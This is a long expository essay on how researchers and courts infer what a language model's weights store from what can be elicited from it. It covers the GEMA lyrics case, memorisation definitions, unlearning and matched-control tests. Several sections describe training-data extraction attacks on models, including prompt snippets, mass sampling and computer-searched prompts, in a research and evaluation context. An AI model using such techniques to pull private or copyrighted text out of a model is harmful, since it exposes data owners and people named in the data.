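# Inferring what a neural network stores from what can be elicited from it

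## The two inferences, and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit that text well. Anything the trained model retains of a novel, a person's address or a method in chemistry must be stored in the weights, and people have quite different reasons for wanting to know what they contain.

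One can point to the bits on an ordinary disk that make up a document, but even the people who build a language model typically do not know precisely what it retains or where, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. Some researchers have tried to read weights directly. Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could identify the game a small network plays from the network's raw numbers. A follow-up, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), found that such a model recovers some real structure, but found no sign that it traces the computation from input to output. Part of the apparent success may not require reading the weights, since 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs already suggest a network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. For models of practical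 size, researchers usually infer what the weights store from the model's behaviour, and they do so in two ways.

In the forward inference, we conclude that a model's weights store X because the model produced X. In the converse inference, we conclude that the weights do not store X because nobody could make the model produce it. Here, weights "store" X if they carry information about X, whether or not the model ever outputs it. Elicitation is any procedure for revealing what a model stores, such as asking a single question, making thousands of repeated attempts, training the model further or examining its internal state.

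Each inference depends on an assumption that people rarely state. Inferring that a model stores X because a procedure elicited X assumes that the procedure would not have produced X otherwise. Inferring that the model does not store X because the procedure failed to elicit it assumes that the procedure would have succeeded if the weights did store X. A procedure can satisfy either assumption and fail the other. A question asked once, without hints, contains none of the answer, so a full answer is good evidence of storage, but the question will miss much of what the model stores. A prompt with many hints will elicit more, but its successes are weaker evidence because the hints may have supplied part of the answer.

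### A song's lyrics

GEMA, a German collecting society for music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, and the Munich Regional Court, LG München I, ruled in November 2025. GEMA's lawyers had simply asked ChatGPT for a song's lyrics, chorus or first verse, with no web search running. The chatbot replied with lyrics that were altered in places but clearly recognisable, and nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on the songs. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judges compared the replies with the originals and concluded that the models had memorised the songs. The conclusion is understandable, because the replies contained whole passages and the questions supplied little more than a title, so the rest of the words had to come from another source.

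A chatbot may keep declining a request, however the user words it, for reasons that have nothing to do with what it knows. Its refusals therefore don't show that it lacks the text, whereas a person who is willing to recite a poem but never manages to probably does not know it. In September 2026, Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the instructions that Anthropic gives its Claude models at the start of each conversation in its apps. Those for Claude Fable 5.1 contained a new passage forbidding song lyrics "in whole or in part". The passage appeared within days of a lawsuit by Sony's and Warner's music publishers, who allege that Claude can reproduce copyrighted lyrics (Fortune, 2026).

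A refusal under such an instruction looks the same whether or not the lyrics are in the weights. The instruction also requires the model to keep declining reworded requests for the rest of the conversation, so ten refusals in a row provide hardly more information than one. The instruction is not part of the weights. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, system prompt updates do not apply to the Claude API, which programmers use to send requests to the models.

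### From prompt to output

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a number. The prompt is all the text the model has when it begins to answer. It includes the user's question, any instructions the operator has added that the user doesn't see, and any web page a search tool has fetched. The network processes the prompt in layers, each of which combines its weights with the results of the layer before. These intermediate results, called activations, are specific to each input, while the weights stay the same across inputs.

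At the end of this computation, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In Lemley and Cooper's example, "Potter" may get a high probability after "Harry", and "Truman" a lower one. A separate rule then picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the whole computation runs again for the next token.

The probability of a longer continuation follows by multiplication. For three tokens a, b and c:

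P(a, b, c | prompt) = P(a | prompt) × P(b | prompt, a) × P(c | prompt, a, b)

If the model assigns the first token a probability of 0.5, the second 0.9 given the first, and the third 0.8 given the first two, the probability of all three together is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product for continuations of any length. Over fifty tokens, a probability of 0.9 per token gives a joint probability of about 0.5 per cent, while 0.99 per token gives about 60 per cent. To reproduce a long passage reliably, a model must therefore assign a probability close to 1 to almost every token.

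The output also depends on the rule for picking tokens. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked, and top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most likely ones. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token each time. Suppose the first token in the example had a probability of 0.4 and some other token had 0.45. Greedy decoding would then never produce the continuation from that prompt, although sampling would still produce it in about 29 per cent of attempts (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8).

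Repeated attempts raise the odds further. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.36, ten attempts give about a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. If p is one in a million, it takes about three million attempts to reach a 95 per cent chance.

None of this variation comes from the weights. In a later case against the music generator Suno, LG München I (2026) noted that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, always produces the same probabilities when its internal state and inputs are the same. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, summarises OpenAI's objection in the GEMA case that ChatGPT strings together the most likely words, and its replies to a prompt are therefore not always identical. That is true, but fixed weights can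 make one particular text very likely and still allow others.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights. It trains a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, and strictly speaking produces a different model. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, stresses this when discussing an experiment in which ChatGPT was fine-tuned and pieces of newspaper articles were then extracted from it. The fine-tuned model was no longer the one the public used, and the articles counted as evidence only because they came from the earlier training, not from the fine-tuning examples.

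### Other sources of an output

The forward inference holds only if stored X is the best explanation of the output. This requires ruling out the prompt, general predictability or reasoning, the elicitation procedure, and chance as alternative explanations.

The prompt is the most obvious of them. A capable chatbot told to repeat a sentence will repeat it, whether it comes from a famous novel or this morning's shopping list. Cooper and colleagues ran such a request on 3,000 training texts and 3,000 comparable texts from outside the training data, and the model reproduced both at the same rate. OpenAI offered the Munich court a more ingenious example, a riddle of thirteen small questions whose one-word answers together formed lines from two of the disputed songs. One question asked for six times six, another for the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. The goalkeeper's name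 presumably came from the weights, but whoever wrote the riddle supplied the word order that made the answers a lyric. The court, LG München I, accepted that a user can provoke an output in this way but found the riddle far removed from GEMA's simple questions. The judges seem plainly right about that difference, because a request that names a song does not supply its lyrics.

Predictability is harder to exclude, since a model that has learned a language well can finish many phrases it has never seen. Liu and colleagues, in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), showed that models sometimes complete passages word for word without having seen them verbatim. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a small open model, OLMo-2-1B. The researchers looked for training documents whose first 25 tokens led the model to reproduce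 the next 25, took 1,000 of the passages they found, deleted every exact occurrence from the training data and trained again. The new model also completed some text it had never seen verbatim. However, many of the passages that the original model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which circulate in many near-identical versions. A model that has seen a licence notice with a different year has, for most purposes, seen the notice. Cooper and colleagues therefore object that Liu and colleagues did not account for near-duplicates left in the training data.

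A similar difficulty arises when a model can work out an answer by reasoning. For example, a model may correctly solve a long multiplication that appeared nowhere in its training data. Its weights then hold some method of multiplying, but it would be a mistake to infer that they hold the result.

The procedure can also supply the information it appears to extract. Cooper and colleagues re-ran a published method in which a computer searches for a prompt that is shorter than a target sentence and makes the model output that sentence. The method's inventors had shown that it works on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It worked equally well on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the developers of the model, Llama 2 13B, had finished collecting its training data. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but success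 with this method is not evidence that it did. Fine-tuning carries a greater risk of the same problem, because its examples may teach the model what the experimenter hopes to uncover.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared several ways of leading a model to the same prediction, including showing it a series of outcomes, telling it the rate, and "steering" it, which means adding numbers to its activations while it runs. The predictions could agree at first and differ later. In two models with 8 billion weights each, sixteen new observations undid a belief that steering had installed, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. Someone who saw only the first prediction could not have told which method had produced it.

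Chance is not a serious explanation for long matching texts, though people outside the field tend to raise it first, often with the image of a monkey that types Shakespeare if it has long enough. Random draws from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a given three-token sequence once in 10¹⁵ tries, and the Munich judges excluded chance by pointing to the length and complexity of the lyrics. Cooper and colleagues add that the monkey is the wrong comparison, since a good model writes fluent prose even if it has never seen the text in question. The relevant measure is how much more likely the text is than comparable text from outside the training data. Coincidence is a real concern when matches are short and attempts are many. Cooper criticises a study that generated about a hundred times as much text as each book contained and counted every run of five matching words; some of those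 runs would appear whatever the model had read.

### A search too weak to find what is there

The converse inference, that text which was not elicited is not stored, can be wrong mainly because the procedure was not good enough. The prompt may have been wrong, greedy decoding may have missed a continuation that sampling would have reached, or there may have been too few attempts. In a commercial product, a filter may have removed the text before it reached the user.

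Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly the whole of the first *Harry Potter* book from a short snippet of its opening. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced only plausible prose in a similar style. That failure alone does not show whether the weights lack the novel's text or the procedure failed to elicit it. However, the invented prose named characters from the book whom the prompt had not mentioned, so the model had apparently retained something of *Sandman Slim*. Anyone who reasons from the failure therefore has to specify whether they mean that the model lacks the novel's wording or all knowledge of it.

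Developers sometimes design the test before training. The developers of Apertus, an openly released family of models, placed passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, in the training data at varying frequencies. They also used a training method that skips selected tokens, so that the model never learns a passage as one unbroken string. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the finished models' continuations of these passages overlapped with the originals no more than a baseline level, regardless of how often the passages had appeared in training. The developers concluded that they had mitigated verbatim memorisation. This is better evidence than most failures to elicit a text, because the developers knew which passages were in the training data and how often each appeared. But the test covers only word-for-word continuation from a passage's own preceding text, so a model could pass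 it and still store the story's plot.

### Who relies on these inferences

Privacy and copyright researchers use the forward inference whenever they extract a text from a model and report that the model had memorised it. Courts have begun to do the same, and with more than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI pending by Lemley and Cooper's count, prospective plaintiffs now write to researchers for usable evidence. Researchers who work on unlearning, the removal of chosen content from a trained model, need the converse, that content which no longer comes out is gone. Some build it into their definitions. *Scrub It Out!* (2025), on erasing sensitive data from models that write code, counts a string as memorised only if some prefix from the training data makes it the model's most likely continuation. A string that no such prefix elicits is therefore not memorised by definition, but the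 weights may still carry information about it. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities rely on the converse most, because a developer may release a model based on their failure to make it do something harmful.

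## What it means for a network to store something

If a model's weights carry information about X, they would have come out differently had X been different. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) makes this idea exact, using the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, as it was, or in 1949. If it had been founded in 1949, encyclopaedias and other texts would give that year, and a developer could train the same model in that world. The two sets of weights would differ anyway, because training is partly random. If the change of year makes no predictable difference to the weights, they hold no information about the founding date.

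The formal version uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Call the answer Y and the trained weights θ, and let U(θ) be the weights after a developer has tried to remove the fact. The removal is complete if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Uncertainty between two equally likely years is 1 bit. Weights that allow a correct guess 90 per cent of the time carry about 0.53 bits about the year, and weights that allow one only half the time carry none. Weights that lead to the wrong guess every time carry the full bit, because anyone who knew this could reverse the guess. A developer who trains a model to answer 1949 because the correct year is 1948 has therefore not removed the information, even though the model will never answer correctly.

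Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. A model that has never seen the WHO's founding date can still rule out a million years ago if it has a rough idea of what the WHO is. Mathematical truths cause a different problem. The number 2¹⁰⁰ has only one possible value, so there is no uncertainty for the weights to reduce, and the mutual information is zero even if the model has memorized all 31 digits. Mutual information is also hard to measure in practice, because it describes a population of possible training runs and an investigator usually has one finished model. Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly, by checking whether training a model on some supposedly removed facts brings back others.

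### Leaving an item out

One can also ask how the model would differ if it had never seen the item. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, call this counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation of x = how well models trained with x predict it − how well models trained without x predict it

This measure is meant to filter out familiar phrases, templates and public knowledge, which most earlier measures counted as memorised largely because they are common. A letter that appears in one training document can score high, while a proverb scores close to zero.

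The counterfactual definition suits rare texts much better than common knowledge, because it handles repetition badly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models emit more memorised text the more often it is duplicated in the training data. A text with a thousand copies is therefore among those a model is most likely to emit. Yet leaving out one copy changes almost nothing, because 999 remain, so measured copy by copy the model has memorised none of them. Leaving out every copy would require someone to decide what counts as a copy, which was already awkward for software licences. For well-known facts, it is unworkable. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, think it plausible that one pass through Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, presents the capital of the United States a million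 times.

### Storage as compression

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines memorisation for a single trained model and a single text. Under this definition, a model has memorised a text if the text can be encoded in fewer bits with the model than without it. The definition is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. That length can't be computed in general, so the paper estimates it from probabilities, using the fact that a text to which a model assigns probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits.

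A good model shortens almost any sensible text, so Morris and colleagues subtract what a reference model can do. In their work on real text this is a model trained on much more data, which stands in for general knowledge of the language:

memorised bits ≈ −log₂ p(x | reference) − (−log₂ p(x | model))

The amount a model has memorised is the number of bits it saves relative to the reference, or zero if the reference does better. Suppose the reference gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 1/8, so that encoding the passage takes 150 bits. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.99, encoding takes less than one bit, and the model has memorised about 149 bits. The model saves nothing on the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ if the reference can do the arithmetic, because the reference predicts them too.

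By this definition, a model can store a good deal that it never produces. If it gives each token of the same passage a probability of 1/4, it has saved 50 bits, but its chance of generating the passage from the preceding text is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, too small for any feasible number of attempts to succeed. Morris and colleagues found something similar. With some models, they could tell training texts from other texts very reliably, with a score of 0.97 out of 1, but could not extract any of the training texts.

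However, the number of memorised bits depends on the reference model as well as the weights. When the reference was the best available model, the amount that small models had memorised rose with the size of the training set, then fell as the small models began to predict worse on average than the reference. Counterfactual memorisation is a special case in which the reference is a model of the same family that was not trained on the item.

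### How much fits, and what follows for one item

To measure how much a network can store, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on random strings of tokens. These strings have no pattern to learn, so anything a model stores about them is memorised. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision went unused.

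Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies made up of facts such as a person's birthday or employer. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must store. The result was 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When the training data contained seven times as much useless text as biographical text, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

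*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats these results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. The two figures measure slightly different things, since one is for raw strings and the other is for facts that a model can use in answers. Both come from artificial data, and Morris and colleagues regard theirs as a lower bound because training may not find the best weights.

Such a limit does rule out some claims. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can hold about 29 billion bits, or less than 0.002 bits per training token, so it cannot store anywhere near all of its training data. It also could not store a million novels word for word, if each has 100,000 tokens and takes 3 bits per token beyond what general knowledge of the language supplies.

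But one of those novels would take up only 300,000 bits, or about one hundred-thousandth of the total. Morris and colleagues prove that what a model memorises about separate items cannot add up to more than its capacity. This limits the sum but doesn't determine how the model divides it among items. It is therefore a bad argument to say that a model is too small to contain a particular book, unless there is also a reason why that book would be among those left out. The reason would need to be strong if the book appears many times in the training data.

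### The decoder problem

Getting content out of weights takes a decoder, which may be a prompt, a small classifier or another round of training. If we put no limit on the decoder, any network counts as storing anything. For example, suppose we write a network's random weights and a novel as binary strings of equal length, and use a list of the positions where they differ as the decoder. Flipping the bits of the weights at those positions produces the novel. A different list would produce a different novel from the same weights, so the novel comes from the list rather than the network.

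The mistake is harder to notice when a computer learns the decoder. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) took image-recognition networks with random weights and left those weights unchanged. They trained only a score for each weight, using labelled photographs, and switched off all but the 30 per cent of weights with the highest scores in each layer. What remained of one large network, a Wide ResNet-50, correctly classified 73.3 per cent of the test pictures in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. A smaller network, about the size of what remained and trained in the normal way, had the same accuracy.

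They explain this by the number of subnetworks. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork performs well, and S the number of subnetworks. The chance that none of them performs well is effectively (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network gets wider, because S grows so fast. In that sense, the random network already contained the good subnetwork. But there are so many ways to keep 30 per cent of 69 million weights that specifying one takes up to about 61 million bits. The random weights were set without using any photographs, so anything the subnetwork has learned about dogs comes from the choice of which weights to keep.

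The compression definition guards against this to some extent, because the shortest program that turns the weights into the text has to include any list of corrections, and the list counts towards its length. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit on the decoder openly. They first specify a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear classifiers. They then ask how much better the best predictor in the family can predict Y when it has X than when it has nothing:

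I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Each H_V is the smallest average prediction error, in bits, that any member of the family can achieve. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. Here X would be the weights, or activations computed from them, and Y the content. There is also a version for single cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can be negative, which happens when a predictor would have done better without the input.

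The subtraction gives no credit to a decoder that already has the answer built in, because it does equally well without the weights. If the weights are independent of the content, as random weights are, the usable information is zero for every family of decoders. But researchers estimate usable information from a finite sample, which a very flexible decoder can fit by accident, and the error bound that Xu and colleagues derive widens as the family becomes more complex. It is therefore sensible to run the same decoder on a matched control, such as a random network or a model known to lack the content. If the decoder succeeds there too, its success on the original model is no evidence of storage. The prompt search failed this test when it recovered Jalen Brunson's remark from a model trained before he made it.

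### Content that is present but out of reach

Xu and colleagues give the example of someone who intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computing power would reveal the plans, but an eavesdropper with ordinary computers learns almost nothing from them. Decrypting the messages adds no information in the classical sense, but it raises the usable information from about zero to whatever the plaintext provides.

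Suppose a network has memorised an encrypted file and the key appears nowhere in its training data. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the weights store the file's contents, because different contents would have produced different weights. For a user without the key, however, the usable information, I_V, is practically nil. I_V is the more relevant measure if the worry is what today's users can do with the model, though it changes as soon as someone obtains the key. Deeb and Roger's stricter definition is more appropriate for anyone who has promised to erase the file.

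### What a model can work out

A network can store a fact that no training document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place it was paired with, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had already memorised. They then asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The model could identify it as Paris without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

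To check that the model was not just favouring famous cities, they measured how often it gave the same answer when asked about the other places. It beat this baseline on every type of question. A model that had not been fine-tuned essentially failed when they put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt. This suggests that the fine-tuned model identified the city during training rather than working it out for each question. The ability was inconsistent. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which failed to learn certain mathematical functions on a similar task. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports related results, including models that can describe a behaviour after training on examples of it.

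By the mutual-information definition, the fine-tuned weights store the identity of City 50337, because training on distances from Tokyo would have produced different weights. Counterfactual memorisation, measured one document at a time, would presumably miss this, since deleting one of about five thousand distances should make little difference. The experiment also shows that deleting every statement of a fact from the training data does not guarantee that the model cannot know it. Treutlein and colleagues had this problem in mind, and used the unknown city to stand for a dangerous fact whose traces survive in other documents.

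A model may work out other conclusions only when asked. If it stores two people's birth dates, it can work out who is older, even if no text compares them and the weights contain no separate record of the answer. Mutual information does not distinguish this case from a stored comparison, because the weights determine the answer either way. The distinction matters to someone who wants to remove the comparison, because the model can still work it out as long as it stores both dates.

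### Facts and abilities

An ability such as multiplying is harder to define than a fact because it has no single answer that could have been different. When Deeb and Roger used an existing set of questions on hazardous knowledge, they dropped those that test abilities because their test requires separate facts that do not help a model guess one another.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. By this definition, a model can have a capability it usually doesn't use, and a lucky success isn't enough to show that it has one. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as trying for a language model, because a refusal, a misread question and a real inability can all produce the same score.

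*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) replaces trying with a measurement. A capability is present if the model's average score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes in wording. It is latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. This test is easy to apply, but its result depends on the chosen prompts. Fine-tuning is also hard to classify under it, because fine-tuning is training and yet sometimes seems to bring out what was already there. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a model may perform the same before further training whether a capability is latent or absent.

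### Storage without a location

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. Explicit knowledge is what people often picture when they think of a stored fact, an entry in a database with a place of its own. Conformity requires only that the network's behaviour fit the rule. A network that tells cats from dogs conforms to a rule about ears, but it may equally conform to one about pupils, and its correct answers do not show which it uses. Tacit knowledge is an internal structure that causes the behaviour but cannot simply be read off. Budding's main evidence is an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then also said that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

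Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact. They used it to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence until the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to see where the answer returns. For the city of the Space Needle, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001. The researchers then rewrote each fact by editing the weights of one layer at a time.

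Average edit success was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last. With the choice of layer controlled for, the causal tracing results explained only 0.1 per cent of the variation in edit success. Being able to change a fact by editing a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact. Causal tracing may still correctly show where information passes through the network when it answers a particular prompt, but that is a different question from which weights one could change to alter the answer.

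A network may not store each fact in a single set of weights. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested 230 facts at 105 points during the training of a 7-billion-weight model, in formats such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model drew on a single store, then once it could give a fact in one format, it should soon be able to give it in every other format it had mastered. This did not happen in 47.9 per cent of the cases they could test. Part of the reason may be that picking the right answer from a list takes less knowledge than producing it. Consistent with this, facts that first appeared in such formats were much less likely to carry over to others.

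In other models, Elhelo and colleagues searched for small sets of components that supported one fact in one format. Switching off such a set typically reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89 per cent, but reduced accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, by no more than 8 per cent. They found the sets by training masks, much as Ramanujan and colleagues did, so the decoder problem also applies here. They checked the masks on wordings not used to train them, but the evidence from the course of a model's training seems to me more secure, because it needs no mask.

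The model recovered much of the lost accuracy when it could reason in writing before answering, apparently because it could then use components that serve other formats. Elhelo and colleagues did not establish how many such sets of components support a given fact, and disabling one set does not prove that the model no longer stores the fact.

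## When reproduced text shows memorisation

Long passages of text are the easiest stored content to check, because an investigator can compare a model's output with the training data word for word. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and others ran the first study to extract training text from a large language model. They prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with short snippets from the internet, searched Google for what it wrote next, and confirmed that about 600 passages came from its training data.

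Carlini and colleagues defined a string as extractable if some prompt made it the model's most likely output. They conceded in a footnote, which Cooper and colleagues quote, that a request to repeat a sentence would make any sentence extractable. Carlini's team used only short prompts to avoid this, but still got many false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated. A capable model continues such text correctly even if it has not memorised any document that contains it. The team therefore kept only outputs whose probability was unexpectedly high by the standard of a smaller model or an ordinary file-compression program.

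Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, searched the training data automatically instead of using Google. They prompted nine open models with five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and counted an extraction whenever at least 50 consecutive tokens also appeared in the model's training data. To choose that length, they looked for accidental overlap in news articles more recent than the largest training sets. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings from its training data.

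This is a strong argument. A five-token snippet cannot contain the next fifty tokens, and human authors do not write the same fifty tokens by accident, so most of this text must have come from the weights. But the news articles show only how rarely human writers produce the same text. Training makes a language model good at guessing what people write, so we also need to know how often it correctly guesses long passages it has never seen.

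### A comparison with unseen text

Cooper and colleagues require this comparison for any claim of memorisation. When they asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, to repeat Wikipedia entries, it copied the opening exactly for 70.1 per cent of those in its training data and 70.6 per cent of newer ones. Someone who had tested only the training entries could have reported that the model had memorised 70 per cent of them.

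In a matched comparison, the investigator runs the same procedure on control text that the model cannot have memorised. The controls should resemble the text under test in source, format, length and anything else that affects how predictable it is. Unlike the test for counterfactual memorisation, this comparison uses one model and varies the text. This makes it far more practical for large models, which are too expensive to retrain for every passage.

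Suppose someone wants to know whether a model has memorised a particular Wikipedia passage. They first collect N control passages from entries written after the model's training data ends. They then give the model the beginning of each passage and record the probability it assigns to the rest, which serves as the passage's score. Finally, they count the controls that do at least as well as the passage under test:

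p = (1 + number of controls with a score at least as high) / (N + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the passage itself, so p is the passage's rank among all N + 1 passages, divided by N + 1. If the model had not been trained on the passage, its score would be like one more draw from the controls. Every rank would then be equally likely, and the chance of ranking in the top K would be K / (N + 1). A small p therefore means that a passage the model was not trained on would rarely score so well. Cooper and colleagues call this a conformal test, after an established statistical method that uses ranks in the same way.

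With 5,000 controls and a tolerated false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, K is 5, because 0.1 per cent of 5,001 is just over 5. The passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher than the fifth-best control. If exactly four controls score at least as high as the passage, p is 5/5,001, or 0.09998 per cent. The lowest possible p is 1/5,001, when the passage scores higher than every control, so a stronger claim requires more controls.

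The guaranteed false-claim rate of 0.1 per cent is an average over all the sets of controls that the investigator might have drawn. For one particular set, the true rate will usually lie between 0.03 and 0.2 per cent. The guarantee also applies to each passage separately, so someone who tested 5,000 unseen passages should expect about five false claims. Cooper and colleagues calculate that keeping the chance of even one false claim among 5,000 passages below 0.1 per cent would take about five million controls.

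The test needs no special rule to exclude prompts that ask the model to repeat a sentence, because these prompts raise the scores of the controls as much as those of the training text. The threshold rises too, so nothing passes. A passage that fails the test may still be stored in the weights.

### How long a match has to be

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced exactly the next 10 or 50 tokens.

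| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced, greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a passage must exceed, at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With ten tokens, the model reproduced enough unseen control passages to account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction (1.84 / 7.54). The comparison does not show which matches make up that quarter. With fifty tokens, the model reproduced only one control passage, which was later found to contain text from before the cut-off.

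The last two rows use the probabilities the model assigns, not just its single most likely continuation. Ten tokens are often so easy to predict that only a probability close to one is evidence of memorisation. Fifty tokens are so hard to predict exactly that a probability of about one in 100,000 is already unusually high. The longer test therefore detects more memorisation, even though the model reproduces fewer passages in it.

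These results support the 50-token convention for ordinary encyclopaedia prose. The convention is still only a substitute for the comparison, because a model may well reproduce fifty tokens of a repetitive text without having memorised it.

### Text seen in another form

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports that models can complete passages absent from their training data, which appears to undermine the inference from reproduced text to memorisation. Morris and colleagues make a similar argument. Cooper and colleagues object to both papers that the training data may still contain near-duplicates of such passages. One of the completed passages came from the US Constitution, which will appear in training data in many slightly different copies. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a passage as unseen only if the training data contains nothing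 within a chosen distance of it, such as a certain number of changed tokens.

All the Wikipedia controls came from entries dated after the cut-off, but twelve of the 5,000 contained older text. When Cooper and colleagues removed those twelve, the measured rate of memorisation at the strictest setting rose from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent, because a few high-scoring copies had pushed up the threshold for everything else. Undetected copies among the controls therefore make the test too cautious. If the controls are instead harder to predict than the text under test, the threshold will be too low and the test will overstate memorisation. For some texts, such as Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, no well-matched controls exist because the author wrote nothing after the cut-off.

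However, if researchers can use this reply to dismiss every completed passage as a near-duplicate after the fact, no result could count against them. In their work on books, Cooper and colleagues guarded against this by removing a control passage only if they could trace it to an earlier source, and a person checked every case.

Specifying what the extraction is supposed to prove resolves much of the disagreement. Near-duplicates are a problem for showing that a developer trained on a particular document, because the model may have learned the same words from another copy. They are less of a problem for showing that the weights store the words, since training on a near-duplicate is enough to put them there. Completions that the model could produce just because the text is predictable would undermine both conclusions. In the Wikipedia experiment, these were common at ten tokens and almost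 absent at fifty.

### Prompts found by computer search

Avi Schwarzschild and others developed the prompt search that succeeded on both Wayne Gretzky's line and Jalen Brunson's remark. In 2024, they proposed dividing the length of a text by the length of the prompt found for it, both in tokens. They took a ratio above 1 as a sign of memorisation, reasoning that whatever the prompt does not supply must come from the weights. With Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for Gretzky's 17-token line, a ratio of 1.21, and a 22-token prompt for Brunson's 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05.

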